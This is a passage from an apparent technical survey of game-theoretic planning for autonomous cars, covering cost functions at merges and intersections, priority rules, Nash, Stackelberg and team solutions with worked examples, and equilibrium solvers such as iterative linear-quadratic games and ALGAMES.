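| Players in the largest game | 1 | 6.2 | 1.8 |
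| Time to compute a plan (seconds) | 0.005 | 6.4 | 2.2 |

The local games had one collision in 500 seconds of traffic. The single game did worse partly because the solver sometimes failed to find an adequate solution with so many players, so its result reflects the solver's limits at least as much as any flaw in using one big game. The car-following rule's collision count is also inflated, because new cars kept appearing after traffic had stopped. Even the local games took far too long to plan for a simulation in which cars made a new decision every 0.1 seconds, though Jamgochian and colleagues attribute this to the complicated polynomials they used to describe the paths.

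Every path is fixed and known, so the formulation leaves out the need to guess where other cars will exit, which makes real roundabouts hard to enter. The players also know one another's cost functions.

### An unsignalled intersection

Hang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Driving Conflict Resolution of Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, keep both steering and acceleration as controls and use a bicycle model. All the vehicles are autonomous. Each has an aggressiveness $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, which divides the running cost between safety and efficiency:

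$$g_i = (1-\alpha_i)\,g_i^{\text{safety}} + \alpha_i\,g_i^{\text{efficiency}}.$$

The efficiency part charges for driving below the maximum speed. The safety part covers lane-keeping, closing in on the car ahead, and conflicts with crossing or merging traffic. For these conflicts, it compares when the two cars would reach the conflict point at their current speeds, $t_i$ and $t_j$:

$$\frac{1}{(t_i - t_j)^2 + \varepsilon}.$$

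The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the penalty finite when the arrival times are equal. Two cars travelling at 8 metres per second, 20 and 24 metres from the point, would arrive half a second apart, giving a penalty of about 4. If one slows so that they arrive 2 seconds apart, the penalty drops to about 0.25. The penalty is the same whichever car goes first, so it pushes the cars towards whichever order is already emerging. One weakness is that a car's arrival time grows without limit as it comes to a stop. Khakpour and colleagues designed their conflict term partly to avoid dividing by small speeds.

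Hang and colleagues tested the method on real control hardware connected to simulated traffic. In one test, three cars all turned left. When all three had an aggressiveness of 0.5, two slowed down for the third. When the first two cars had values of 0.8 and 0.9, both went fast and passed very close to each other. In the version of the game where one car commits first, the shortest time to collision between those two fell from 3.82 seconds to 0.80. In a test with five cars, a left-turning car with an aggressiveness of 0.85 sped up and took the middle lane, and another car had to give way. When its aggressiveness was 0.20, the left-turning car slowed down and stayed behind the car ahead.

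Changing $\alpha$ alone can therefore change both the order and the path. It can also make the model unreasonable. At $\alpha = 1$, a driver has no reason to avoid a crash or even stay in lane, because both come under safety, which then has no weight. Human drivers in a hurry may accept smaller margins, but they still care about avoiding collisions.

### Priority rules

None of the cost functions so far includes a traffic rule. If the players are also identical, the game may not determine who goes first. In a simulation in *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026), two cars in a symmetric Nash game avoided a collision, but both yielded. A difference in starting speed was enough to determine the order.

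Hu and colleagues represent priority by giving drivers different penalties for departing from their target speeds. In their simulation, eight cars cross an intersection without signals, and the penalty is 30 times as large for drivers on the major road as for those on the minor road (a weight of 300 against 10). In the two-second example above, making the penalty on one driver's adjustments 30 times as large would leave the other to do about 97% of the adjusting. The major-road cars in the simulation kept close to their target speeds. When Hu and colleagues gave every driver the same weight, the crossing order changed.

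This is convenient, but a legal duty to yield is different from being in less of a hurry. A driver on the minor road may be late for work and still have to wait.

Shu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Making in Urban Traffic*, calculate right of way explicitly. Their program uses the signs and each road user's type, likely path and distance from the stop line to give each one a number from −1 to 1. Pedestrians on a crossing get 1, and a car that has to stop at a sign gets −1. A car with ordinary priority over another gets a small positive value, and the other car gets a small negative one.

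For cars with these smaller values, the number rescales the cost function. At the top of the range, the penalties on control effort fall by about a third and the penalties that depend on the state rise by about half, which is meant to make the car more assertive. This effect isn't obvious from the formula, since driving too slowly and being too close are both penalised more heavily. But the number also affects the solver's starting guess, in which cars with priority speed up slightly and cars without it slow down. A separate term makes a car stop at the line where the law requires it.

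Shu and colleagues simulated two cars that started from the same positions and speeds in every run, and changed only which road had the yield sign. The car controlled by their game slowed down when its road had the sign and went first when the other road had it. An earlier version of the game, which had no traffic rules, made the car yield even when it had priority. Computing a plan took less than 30% of the 0.1 seconds available for each step.

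They then ran the planner on a full-size university shuttle bus at an intersection where only one of the two roads has stop signs. In the run they present, the bus halted at the stop sign after 3 seconds. It waited for an oncoming vehicle to turn left and a pedestrian to cross, and had begun to move by 6 seconds. It then drove slowly for pedestrians on the far side and accelerated at about 12 seconds, once the road was clear.

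The run shows that a differential game with traffic rules can control a large vehicle among real road users in real time. It is weak evidence that the game itself helped, because Shu and colleagues don't report the number of runs or failures on the road and tested no other planner there. A predict-then-plan system could also have stopped, waited for everyone with priority and driven on.

Rules also can't replace the safety terms. *Hierarchical Game-Based Multi-Agent Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) simulates a car meeting a driver who ignores the rules. The car drives into the offender when its payoff covers only rules, but stops in time when the payoff also covers safety.

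### Who counts as a player

Adding players makes a game more realistic but quickly makes it harder to solve. Qiu, Ouano and colleagues (2025) found in *A Player Selection Network for Scalable Game-Theoretic Prediction and Planning* that solution time grows roughly with the cube of the number of players, so halving the number cuts the time to about an eighth.

Modellers therefore leave some road users out of the game. The simplest methods include everyone within a certain distance, or a fixed number of nearest neighbours. Both need tuning for each kind of scene. A fixed number, for example, may be too many on a quiet road and too few on a busy one. Hang and colleagues start a game between two cars only if the predicted risk of collision passes a threshold, which nearly halved their computing time. Qiu and colleagues trained a neural network to choose the players from everyone's recent movements.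 It typically excluded 50% to 75% of the possible players while keeping prediction and planning about as good as in the full game. The tests used simulated agents and recorded pedestrians, rather than cars at junctions.

How a planner treats road users left out of the game matters for safety. In Jamgochian and colleagues' roundabout, the players must still avoid the forecast path of a car outside the game. In Qiu and colleagues' smaller games, the calculation doesn't include the people left out at all, so leaving out the wrong person could make the planner steer straight at them.

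A smaller game can also give the wrong answer about who should go. *Hierarchical Game-Based Multi-Agent Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* includes a scene with three cars in which the planner's car arrives after car 2. If the planner plays a separate game against each of the other cars and takes the more cautious result, its car yields to car 2. A game that includes all three cars shows that the planner's car can safely go, because car 2 has to wait for car 3, which arrived even earlier.

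At the other extreme, *Planning Autonomous Vehicle Maneuvering in Work Zones Through Game-Theoretic Trajectory Generation* (Nour, Sarkar and Zaki, 2026) models a lane closure as a game between only the merging car and the nearest car behind it in the next lane. The method chooses between sampled trajectories instead of solving a differential game, but choosing which cars to include raises the same problem. The car behind is usually the one most affected by the merge. If the car in front of the gap brakes, however, neither player's plan accounts for this until the next replanning, which may be 2 seconds away.

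### How far ahead to look

The horizons in these models are similar. Le Cleac'h and colleagues use 3 seconds when replanning continuously, Jamgochian and colleagues 4, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues 5 at their intersection, and Nour and colleagues 6.

The length of the planning horizon can determine whether two drivers' plans affect each other at all. If two cars are 4 seconds from a conflict point and the horizon is 2 seconds, neither plan reaches the point. Unless the cost function accounts for what happens beyond the horizon, as Hang and colleagues' does by including arrival times, each driver's best plan is to carry on as if the other weren't there. By the time the conflict comes within the horizon, only harder manoeuvres may be left.

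The same problem arises on the ramp. At 20 metres per second with a 3-second horizon, the car's plan doesn't include the end of the ramp until it is 60 metres away, which is too close for the car to stop by braking firmly. A terminal cost can help by penalising plans that finish too fast for the length of ramp that remains.

Looking further ahead adds unknowns with every step, and the plan relies for longer on the other drivers having the cost functions that the modeller gave them. If the motorway driver cares more about speed than the model assumes, a one-second plan will be off by a metre or so, but after six seconds the predicted gap may not exist.

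## Which outcome counts as the solution of the game?

For a driver alone on an empty road, the best plan is the one that minimises that driver's cost. When two drivers meet at a merge, each has a separate cost, and the pair of plans that minimises one driver's cost rarely minimises the other's. Game theorists have therefore defined several kinds of solution, based on different assumptions about what the players know and what they commit to.

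| Solution | What the players know | What they commit to |
|---|---|---|
| Open-loop Nash | The starting state and everyone's costs | Each player fixes a complete schedule of controls at the start |
| Feedback Nash | The same, plus the current state at every moment | Each player adopts a rule that turns the current state into a control |
| Stackelberg | The leader knows how the follower will respond, and the follower knows the leader's plan | The leader commits to a plan before the follower chooses |
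| Team | Everyone's costs | All players carry out one joint plan that minimises a weighted sum of their costs |

In both Nash solutions the players are equals, while in a Stackelberg solution one of them has the advantage of committing first. In a team solution, a single decision-maker in effect controls every car.

### Two cars with one choice each

Cars A and B are approaching a merge in different lanes at the same speed. They will reach it in 4 seconds, and A is 2 metres ahead. Each driver picks one constant acceleration and keeps to it until the merge. Over 4 seconds, an acceleration $a$ carries a car $\tfrac12 a \cdot 4^2 = 8a$ metres further than it would otherwise have gone, so A's lead at the merge is

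$$x = 2 + 8(a_A - a_B).$$

Both drivers dislike accelerating and braking, and both want to be at least 10 metres apart:

$$J_i = a_i^2 + 0.1\,\max(0,\,10 - |x|)^2.$$

If neither does anything, the lead stays at 2 metres and each driver pays 6.4.

Suppose that A goes first (in another equilibrium, B does). Let $s = 10 - x$ be the shortfall in the gap, in metres. With $a_B$ held fixed, A's best response makes the derivative of $J_A$ with respect to $a_A$ zero. Each extra unit of $a_A$ reduces $s$ by 8 metres, so the condition is $2a_A - 1.6s = 0$, or $a_A = 0.8s$. The same calculation for B gives $a_B = -0.8s$. Substituting both into the formula for the lead gives $s = 8 - 12.8s$, so $s$ is 0.58 metres. In this Nash equilibrium, A accelerates at 0.46 metres per second squared and B brakes at the same rate. They merge 9.4 metres apart, and each has a cost of 0.25.

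A zero derivative rules out only small improvements, so this calculation finds a local Nash equilibrium. A driver might still gain from a large change, such as A dropping in behind B. That is easy to check in this game. With B braking as planned, A's lowest possible cost for merging behind would be 3.3, and B's for getting in front would be the same, so the equilibrium is also global. This can rarely be guaranteed for planners in real traffic. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues call finding a global Nash equilibrium "generally computationally intractable" and look for a solution based on local approximations instead.

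Now let A commit first, as a Stackelberg leader. B's best response is still $-0.8s$, but A can work out in advance what that will be:

$$a_B = -0.865\,(1 - a_A).$$

For every 0.1 by which A reduces its acceleration, B brakes almost 0.09 harder. Substituting this response into A's cost gives $a_A^2 + 0.117(1 - a_A)^2$, which is lowest at $a_A = 0.10$, so A hardly accelerates and B brakes at 0.77. A's cost drops from 0.25 to 0.10, while B's rises to 0.69. B brakes this hard because, once A has committed, doing so minimises its own cost.

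The team solution minimises $J_A + J_B$. Both drivers' costs include the penalty for a tight gap, so the sum counts it twice, and each driver's adjustment becomes $1.6s$ instead of $0.8s$. A accelerates at 0.48, B brakes at 0.48, and each has a cost of 0.24. This is slightly better for both than the Nash equilibrium, in which neither driver considers how their adjustment helps the other. But the team solution isn't self-enforcing. If B sticks to it, A can ease off to 0.45 and cut its own cost from 0.241 to 0.233, which raises B's cost.

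A predict-then-plan system solves none of these games. If A forecasts that B will hold its speed, then $a_B = 0$ and A's best plan is to accelerate at 0.86. If B makes the same forecast about A, B brakes at 0.86. Each driver has then made nearly all the room that the two of them needed together, and they merge 15.8 metres apart at three times the Nash cost. (Level-k models of drivers start from simple forecasts like these and add a fixed number of rounds of reasoning.)

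| | A's acceleration (m/s²) | B's acceleration (m/s²) | A's lead (m) | A's cost | B's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | +0.46 | −0.46 | 9.4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Stackelberg, A leading | +0.10 | −0.77 | 9.0 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| Team | +0.48 | −0.48 | 9.7 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Each predicts that the other holds speed | +0.86 | −0.86 | 15.8 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If only A plans by forecast and B responds to what A actually does, B needs to brake at only 0.12. A in effect becomes the follower because it treats B's motion as fixed. The comparison makes prediction look worse than it would in practice, though, because the drivers cannot correct themselves. Real planners would soon detect that the gap was opening faster than expected and ease off.

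### When drivers can react to each other

The model reduces four seconds of driving to one number, so neither driver can respond to anything the other does on the way. Because there is no later state to respond to, the open-loop and feedback Nash equilibria are the same. The model also leaves out steering and assumes that the drivers know each other's cost functions exactly. Those functions ignore the drivers' speeds at the merge, where A arrives nearly 4 metres per second faster than B in the Nash solution.

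They differ as soon as each driver makes two choices, an acceleration $a_1$ for the first two seconds and another, $a_2$, for the last two. The first matters more because the car keeps the speed it gains: each unit of $a_1$ moves the car 6 metres further by the merge, and each unit of $a_2$ only 2. With an effort cost of $\tfrac12(a_1^2 + a_2^2)$, a constant acceleration has the same cost as before.

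In the open-loop game, each driver takes the other's whole schedule as fixed. If $s$ is the missing distance, A's best response is $a_1 = 1.2s$ and $a_2 = 0.4s$, and B's is the same with the signs reversed. Together these give $s = 8 - 16s$, so $s$ is 0.47 metres. A accelerates at 0.56 and then at 0.19, and each driver's loss is 0.20.

The solution of the feedback game starts with the second half, when each driver responds to the distance still missing, whatever happened earlier. If the cars are heading for a gap that is $r$ metres too small, then in equilibrium A accelerates and B brakes at $0.4r/2.6$. So for each extra metre of lead A gains in the first half, B brakes less in the second and takes back 0.31 metres. Early acceleration is therefore worth less to A than in the open-loop game, and the best choice of $a_1$ falls from $1.2s$ to $0.83s$. The same reasoning reduces B's early braking.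 A accelerates at 0.53 in the first half and 0.25 in the second, and each driver's cost is 0.21.

With the same cars and costs, both drivers now leave more of the work until later, because each expects the other to make up part of whatever they leave undone. Both end up slightly worse off, despite knowing more. *Open-Loop and Feedback Nash Trajectories for Competitive Racing with iLQGames* (2024) states the general rule that the open-loop and feedback solutions produce the same trajectory with one player, but usually differ with several players and general-sum costs, even if nothing unexpected happens.

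The difference between the open-loop and feedback solutions is small in the merge example, but it can be large in other games. *Cost Inference for Feedback Dynamic Games from Noisy Partial State Observations* (Li, Chiu and colleagues, 2023) describes a game between two players, here called the guide and the chaser. The guide tries to minimise a combination of its own effort and the chaser's distance from a target point. The chaser does the same with its own effort and its distance from the guide. In the open-loop game, the chaser's schedule is fixed, so the guide can't alter where the chaser goes, and its best plan is to stand still. In the feedback game, the guide knows that the chaser will follow, so it moves to draw the chaser to the target. The paper also has a driving version, in which one car tries to guide another into a particular lane. An open-loop model can't represent this influence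 when the guiding car's objective depends on the other car only through where the other car goes.

Li, Chiu and colleagues trace the difference to a property called strong time consistency. The strategies in a feedback equilibrium must still be in equilibrium if the game restarts at any later time from any state, including states the players never expected to reach. Suppose B is distracted and holds speed for the first two seconds of the merge. A's open-loop schedule still prescribes an acceleration of 0.19 for the second half, while A's feedback rule prescribes 0.74 because much more of the gap is missing.

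Replanning repairs most of this fault. If A computes a new open-loop equilibrium after two seconds, it arrives at 0.71. Le Cleac'h and colleagues rely on replanning. But in each new plan the car still treats the other drivers' future controls as fixed, so it doesn't allow for how they will react to it later in the plan.

That is a loss for a car that has to negotiate, and feedback equilibria seem to describe drivers who watch each other better. Many planners use open-loop equilibria anyway because they are much easier to compute. *The Computation of Approximate Generalized Feedback Nash Equilibria* (Laine, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2021) explains that an open-loop game reduces to a single static game in which every player picks a whole trajectory at once. The conditions for a feedback equilibrium also include the rate at which each player's control changes with the state, which is where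 the 0.31 metres came from. Over many time steps, these rates depend on one another in a nested chain that quickly becomes intractable.

Human drivers probably fall somewhere between open-loop and feedback games, because they watch each other but react late and can't see everyone. *Interleaved Information Structures in Dynamic Games* (2026) treats these two games as the extremes of a wider family, which seems to fit traffic better than either extreme.

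### A car that plans on the human's response

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a leader–follower planner. They thought that cars that predict what other drivers will do and then keep out of their way were "defensive and opaque". They also didn't want to solve the full game, because it would take too long, people don't work out equilibria while driving, and it isn't clear which equilibrium a planner should expect.

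Their planner assumes instead that the human driver can tell what the car will do over the next few seconds and responds as well as possible. If $u_R$ is the robot car's plan and $u_H$ the human's, then

$$u_H^*(u_R) = \arg\min_{u_H} J_H(u_R, u_H), \qquad u_R^* = \arg\min_{u_R} J_R\big(u_R,\, u_H^*(u_R)\big).$$

(Sadigh and colleagues maximise rewards, which is the same thing with the signs reversed.) The planner improves the car's plan step by step, following the derivative

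$$\frac{dJ_R}{du_R} = \frac{\partial J_R}{\partial u_R} + \frac{\partial J_R}{\partial u_H}\,\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R}.$$

The last factor measures how the human's response shifts when the car changes its plan. In the two-car example it is 0.865, which let A leave most of the work to B. A planner looking for an open-loop Nash equilibrium omits the second term.

The planner also needs the human's cost function. Sadigh and colleagues estimated it from recordings of one person driving in a simulator. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a cost function under which the recorded behaviour is close to optimal.

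They then gave the car an additional reward for having a particular effect on the human driver, without specifying how the car should achieve it. The car moved in front of the driver to slow them down, and straddled two of the three lanes to push them into the remaining lane on the left or right. At an intersection, it backed up slightly to get the driver to go first, though nobody had programmed this as a signal.

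Sadigh and colleagues tested this on ten people with at least two years' driving experience, using a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In each scenario, they compared the car with one that had no additional reward and only tried to drive fast without colliding. The participants drove significantly more slowly when the car was trying to slow them down, moved further left or right when it was trying to move them that way, and went first at the intersection more often. Their behaviour shifted in the intended direction, though not exactly as the model predicted.

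This is good evidence that a car can deliberately influence a driver, at least in a simulator with only one human driver. It is much weaker evidence for the Stackelberg solution, because the two cars compared had different objectives but the same model of the human. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) provide more direct evidence in a later paper from the group, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*. They report that a car using this model was more efficient than one that treated the person as a moving obstacle. Neither study compared the leader–follower planner with a Nash planner.

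### Does a leader have to be pushy?

Fisac and colleagues criticised planners, including Sadigh and colleagues' planner, for treating the human as a pure follower. To follow the car's plan, the human would have to see or guess it, which is hardly realistic beyond a very short horizon.

The influence term, the second term in the derivative, was tested on a simulated two-lane highway. In one scenario, the autonomous car starts behind a human-driven car in the next lane and has to overtake it and merge in front. With the term included, the autonomous car began to move over before it had passed, and the two collided. Without the term, it overtook first and then merged. In another test, the autonomous car planned 2 seconds ahead on the assumption that the human knew its plan, and came up behind a driver who held a steady 24 metres per second. It kept predicting that the driver would speed up out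 of its way, and had to brake abruptly when the driver didn't.

In other situations the influence term made no difference, and it takes a lot of computation, so Fisac and colleagues left it out. Their evidence comes from a handful of scenarios with a simulated human driver. They had also given the car a preference for being ahead of the human and a slightly higher target speed, so some of its pushy driving came from its objective. Still, one would expect the collision from a car that relies on the other driver giving way when that driver has shown no sign of doing so.

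The objection is stronger if the players share a hard constraint. Le Cleac'h and colleagues point out that when each player's cost depends only on its own motion, an open-loop Stackelberg leader can ignore the collision constraint and leave the follower to satisfy it. In the merge example, if the 10 metres were a strict requirement instead of a preference, A would hold its speed and B would have to brake at 1 metre per second squared. Le Cleac'h and colleagues also say that Nash equilibria gave more natural behaviour than Stackelberg equilibria for open-loop strategies, although they offer this as an observation, not a test result.

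One reply is to keep the leader but shorten its commitment. Fisac and colleagues do this in the longer-range half of their hierarchical planner, which solves a feedback Stackelberg game. The car commits only to its action for the next half second, the human responds to that action, and then both choose again. The probability of each human response is proportional to $e^{Q}$, where $Q$ is how well that response would turn out for the human. Good responses are therefore likely but not certain, so the car still leads but allows for the human ignoring its action. A single setting controls how much the car relies on this model. With the usual setting the car overtook, and when Fisac and colleagues lowered it below about a third of that value, the car stayed behind the human.

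Another option is to choose the leader by the rules of the road. In *Efficient Game-Theoretic Planning with Prediction Heuristic for Socially-Compliant Autonomous Driving*, Li, Trinh and colleagues (2022) argue that drivers in most encounters have different rights of way, so the one with priority can lead. If B is on the motorway and A on the ramp, B would lead, and the accelerations in the example become +0.77 for A and −0.10 for B. That seems fairer than always favouring the autonomous car, but the rest of the paper assumes that the autonomous car leads. The rule also fails to identify a leader where a planner most needs one, at an all-way stop where the drivers disagree about who arrived first.

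They also add a courtesy term to the selfish term in each driver's reward, which addresses a different part of the complaint by making the leader exploit its position less. A courteous leader can still be wrong about whether the other driver has noticed its plan, so the car needs evidence about that particular driver. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues let the car gather this evidence by probing. At an intersection, for instance, it inches forward to find out whether the other driver will let it through, and revises its estimate of that driver's priorities before going further.

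Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, do away with the leader and plan for a team. Their car minimises, in effect,

$$\alpha J_R + (1 - \alpha) J_H,$$

where $\alpha$ is a selfishness factor between 0 and 1. It searches over both cars' actions for the next 6 seconds and replans as it goes. Since it can't control the human, it uses the human's half of the joint plan as a forecast. The human has agreed to nothing, so the method depends on drivers being about as considerate as the chosen $\alpha$ implies.

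At $\alpha = 1$, the car plans as though the human cared only about the car's convenience. Bansal and colleagues argue that the method of Sadigh and colleagues is effectively equivalent to this in their task, unless the car's reward explicitly includes something about the human. The car's reward in that task depends on the other driver only through collisions, which the modelled human will always move to avoid.

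The planner was tested on a double merge, in which two cars start side by side and must swap lanes before the road ends, 100 or 200 metres on. Twenty-one participants drove one of the cars by keyboard, viewing the road from above, and were not told that a program was driving the other. Over 325 trials, the selfishness factor varied from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The participants reached their lane significantly sooner at 0.6 than at 1, and the autonomous car also merged sooner when the factor balanced the two drivers' interests.

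Being considerate didn't worsen the car's performance in this task, which fits the view of merging as a general-sum game. But the result doesn't establish that consideration made the car do better, because changing $\alpha$ changes both the car's objective and its prediction of the human's behaviour. At $\alpha = 1$, the car predicts a degree of self-sacrifice that few drivers would show. Some of the improvement may have come from more accurate prediction.

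## How can an equilibrium be computed fast enough to drive by?

A few lines of algebra solved the two-car merge because each driver made only one or two choices. A five-second game between three cars has 300 unknowns. The planner may have a tenth of a second to find them, during which a car at 20 metres per second travels 2 metres. No general method guarantees a global Nash equilibrium that quickly, so planners look for a local solution, simplify the game or leave out most of the traffic.

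### Why exact solutions are out of reach

An exact feedback solution requires a value function for each player. $V_i(t,x)$ is the cost that player $i$ still has to pay if the scene is in state $x$ at time $t$ and everyone plays the equilibrium from then on. It satisfies

$$-\frac{\partial V_i}{\partial t} = \min_{u_i}\big[\,g_i(t,x,u) + \nabla_x V_i \cdot f(x,u)\,\big],$$

where $u$ stands for everyone's controls and $f$ for the equations of motion. As time passes, the remaining cost falls by what the player pays now, adjusted for whether the cars are moving into better or worse states. These are the Hamilton–Jacobi equations, one for each player. They are coupled because $f$ and $g_i$ depend on all the controls, and every other player chooses a control using a different value function.

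The equations seldom have a closed-form solution, so a program must fill in a table of values, working backwards from the end of the game. With 20 values for each of the eight state variables in a two-car merge, the table has $20^8$ entries, or 25.6 billion, for each player at each time step. The intersection that Fridovich-Keil and colleagues simulated has 14 state variables, so its table would have 1.6 billion billion entries. Each new variable multiplies the table's size by 20, so a computer a thousand times as powerful could handle only two more.

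### Solving an easier game many times

Games with linear motion and quadratic costs are much easier to solve. In them, each player's equilibrium control is a linear function of the state. The two-stage merge was such a game, and in its second half A accelerated by about 0.15 metres per second squared for every metre still missing from the gap. A program can find these functions by working backwards from the last time step, solving a set of linear equations, called coupled Riccati equations, at each step.

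Real cars don't move linearly, but their motion is nearly linear close to any given trajectory. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues use this in their iterative linear-quadratic method:

1. Give each player a starting rule and simulate the result.
2. Around the simulated trajectory, replace the motion with linear equations and each player's cost with a quadratic.
3. Solve this easier game exactly, which gives each player a new rule.
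4. Move part of the way towards the new rules and simulate again, until the trajectory stops changing.

The updated rule for player $i$ is

$$u_i(t) = \hat u_i(t) - P_i(t)\,\big(x(t) - \hat x(t)\big) - \eta\,\alpha_i(t).$$

The hats mark the controls and states from the last simulation. $P_i$ sets how the player reacts if the state departs from that trajectory, $\alpha_i$ is a correction to the planned control, and $\eta$ is the step size, between 0 and 1. A full step often makes the method diverge, because the new trajectory lies too far from the old one for the approximations to hold.

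In a one-player problem, the program can choose the step size $\eta$ by checking that the cost goes down. That check doesn't work in a game, where one player's cost may have to rise as another's falls. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that a small fixed step usually worked, though they have no proof that the method converges. In their hallway simulation, it failed from six of 500 random starts.

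The work in each round grows with the cube of the number of state variables and the cube of the number of players, but only in proportion to the length of the horizon. Doubling the state variables multiplies the work by eight, whereas a table would grow by a factor of billions. At the simulated intersection, one round took under 8 milliseconds on a 2017 laptop, so about 30 rounds fit in the quarter of a second for the whole solution. When replanning, the program starts from its previous solution, which is usually nearly right. This "warm start" let a small robot crossing a room with two people replan in under 50 milliseconds.

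Even when the method converges, the result may not be a Nash equilibrium. The final rules are an equilibrium of the approximate game around the final trajectory. That approximation leaves out some of the ways one player's controls affect another's cost, so a player might still gain by deviating in the real game. The one-player version of the method, by contrast, does converge to local minima.

Fridovich-Keil, Rubies-Royo and Tomlin (2019), in *An Iterative Quadratic Method for General-Sum Differential Games with Feedback Linearizable Dynamics*, removed one of the approximations. They described a car's motion by its velocity along two fixed axes instead of its speed and heading, and had the players choose accelerations along those axes. This makes the motion exactly linear, so the method can take larger steps. The average solving time fell from 0.42 to 0.28 seconds for a roundabout merge with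 four cars and from 0.87 to 0.40 seconds for a three-player intersection, but rose slightly for an overtaking manoeuvre. Converting the answer back into steering requires dividing by the car's speed, so the method fails when a car is stationary, for example while waiting at a yield line.

### Solving everyone's conditions together

Iterative linear-quadratic games normally use penalties to keep cars apart. ALGAMES, a solver by Le Cleac'h and colleagues, handles strict constraints and searches for an open-loop equilibrium.

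ALGAMES sets the derivatives of each player's cost to zero, as in the two-car merge, but it does so for every time step. It first combines each player's cost and constraints into one expression:

$$L_i = J_i + \mu_i^\top D + \lambda^\top C + \tfrac{\rho}{2}\lVert C\rVert^2.$$

$D = 0$ stands for the equations of motion and $C \le 0$ for constraints such as not colliding. The multipliers $\mu_i$ and $\lambda$ act as prices for breaking them, and the last term is an ordinary penalty that ignores constraints the plan meets with room to spare. At an equilibrium, the derivative of each $L_i$ with respect to the trajectory and player $i$'s own controls is zero. ALGAMES stacks these conditions for all players, together with the equations of motion, into one large system $G(y) = 0$ and solves it by Newton's method:

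$$y \leftarrow y - \alpha H^{-1} G(y).$$

Here $y$ contains the unknowns, $H$ is the matrix of derivatives of $G$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The conditions for the two-car merge are linear, so a single full step solves them. For real cars, the program repeats the step from each new guess. It can check its progress by measuring $G$, which should shrink to zero even if a car's cost rises along the way.

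After each solution, ALGAMES raises $\lambda$ in proportion to how badly the plan breaks the constraints, and solves again. This is the augmented Lagrangian method. Take the two drivers who needed to be 2 seconds apart and ended up at 1.90 with a penalty weight of 10. With $\lambda$ starting at zero and the same weight ($\rho = 20$), the first round gives 1.905 seconds, the second 1.995 and the third 1.9998. The gap approaches 2 seconds without an enormous penalty, which would have made the equations harder to solve. (ALGAMES does also increase $\rho$ tenfold each round.)

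Le Cleac'h and colleagues timed ALGAMES against the iterative linear-quadratic method in 2021, with a five-second horizon. These are averages over 100 runs, in milliseconds:

| Scene | Players | ALGAMES | Iterative linear-quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp merge | 2 | 38 | 104 |
| Ramp merge | 3 | 89 | 197 |
| Ramp merge | 4 | 860 | 705 |
| Intersection | 2 | 50 | 752 |
| Intersection | 3 | 116 | 362 |
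| Intersection | 4 | 509 | 1,905 |

ALGAMES was faster except in the four-car merge, where adding the fourth car increased its solve time almost tenfold. The work in one Newton step grows with the cube of the number of players, so the fourth car makes each step only about 2.4 times as much work, and the solver probably needed many more steps. At the intersection, the older method needed penalties ten times as heavy in the two- and four-player games to meet the same limit on constraint violations. Much of its disadvantage there comes from using penalties to enforce strict constraints.

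With warm starts, ALGAMES updated its plan for the merge in 14 milliseconds on average. But the standard deviation was 72 milliseconds, so a few updates must have taken far longer. A car needs a safe fallback for these slow updates.

Like other solvers of its type, ALGAMES can also settle on a saddle point instead of a minimum, because the derivative is zero at both. At a saddle point, a driver could still lower their cost by changing the plan slightly. *Inertia-Corrected Newton Method For Generalized Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games* (Zhang and Tsiotras, 2026) adds a test for this. At a local minimum, a player's cost curves upwards in every direction the constraints allow. Its solver checks this by counting the positive and negative eigenvalues of a matrix that combines the cost's curvature with the constraints. For a player with $d$ unknowns and $t$ active constraints, there should be exactly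 $d$ positive and $t$ negative eigenvalues. If the count is wrong during the search, the solver adds just enough artificial curvature to correct it, which tends to push the next guess away from the saddle.

Zhang and Tsiotras tried the solver on simulated merges and unsignalled intersections with two to eight cars. It often stopped at points that failed the test when run without the correction, especially in the larger games. With the correction and up to ten random starting guesses, all its solutions passed in merges with up to seven cars, and 98% passed with eight. It was also faster than both older methods on the same computer, in both scenes and with every number of cars, so the 2021 times are no longer a good guide to how fast an equilibrium can be computed.

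A more direct check is to measure how much each driver could cut their cost by deviating from the computed solution. *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Driver Interactions* (2026) reports that, in the driver model of Khakpour and colleagues, 93–94% of drivers could not cut their cost by more than 1% once the solver had converged. When the drivers' plans were optimised independently instead, only 58–60% met that standard.

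### Taking turns

In iterative best response, the players take turns finding their best plan while everyone else's stays fixed, until no player changes its plan. If every player has searched thoroughly, the result is a Nash equilibrium by definition.

In the two-car merge, suppose B starts by holding speed. A's best response is to accelerate at 0.86. B then brakes at 0.12, A eases off to 0.76, B brakes at 0.20, and so on towards the equilibrium, where A accelerates at 0.46 and B brakes at 0.46. Each round removes about a quarter of the remaining error, so A needs 14 turns to get within 0.01. The method is slowest when the cars affect each other most. If the drivers care ten times as much about the gap, for example, each round removes only 3% of the remaining error.

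If the 10-metre gap is a strict requirement, the process stops after A's first turn. A creates all the room needed by accelerating at 1 metre per second squared, so B has no reason to do anything. This is a valid generalised Nash equilibrium, but A makes the whole adjustment only because it happened to go first.

Each turn is a one-car planning problem, so engineers can use existing fast planners, and the work per round grows only linearly with the number of players. But Le Cleac'h and colleagues note that convergence is guaranteed only under very restrictive conditions. In their tests, ALGAMES reached a typical level of accuracy 4 to 10 times faster than this method.

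### A coarse game to guide a detailed plan

Fisac and colleagues made the table of values for their planner's coarse game small enough to fill in. On a straight motorway, they reduced the eight variables for two cars to three: how far the autonomous car is ahead of the human's, its position across the road and the difference in speed. They assumed that the human stays in the left lane at about 30 metres per second, and that the autonomous car can choose its sideways speed directly. The grid of 101 × 17 × 43 points has 73,831 entries. A second version, which lets the human change lanes, has 226,800 entries.

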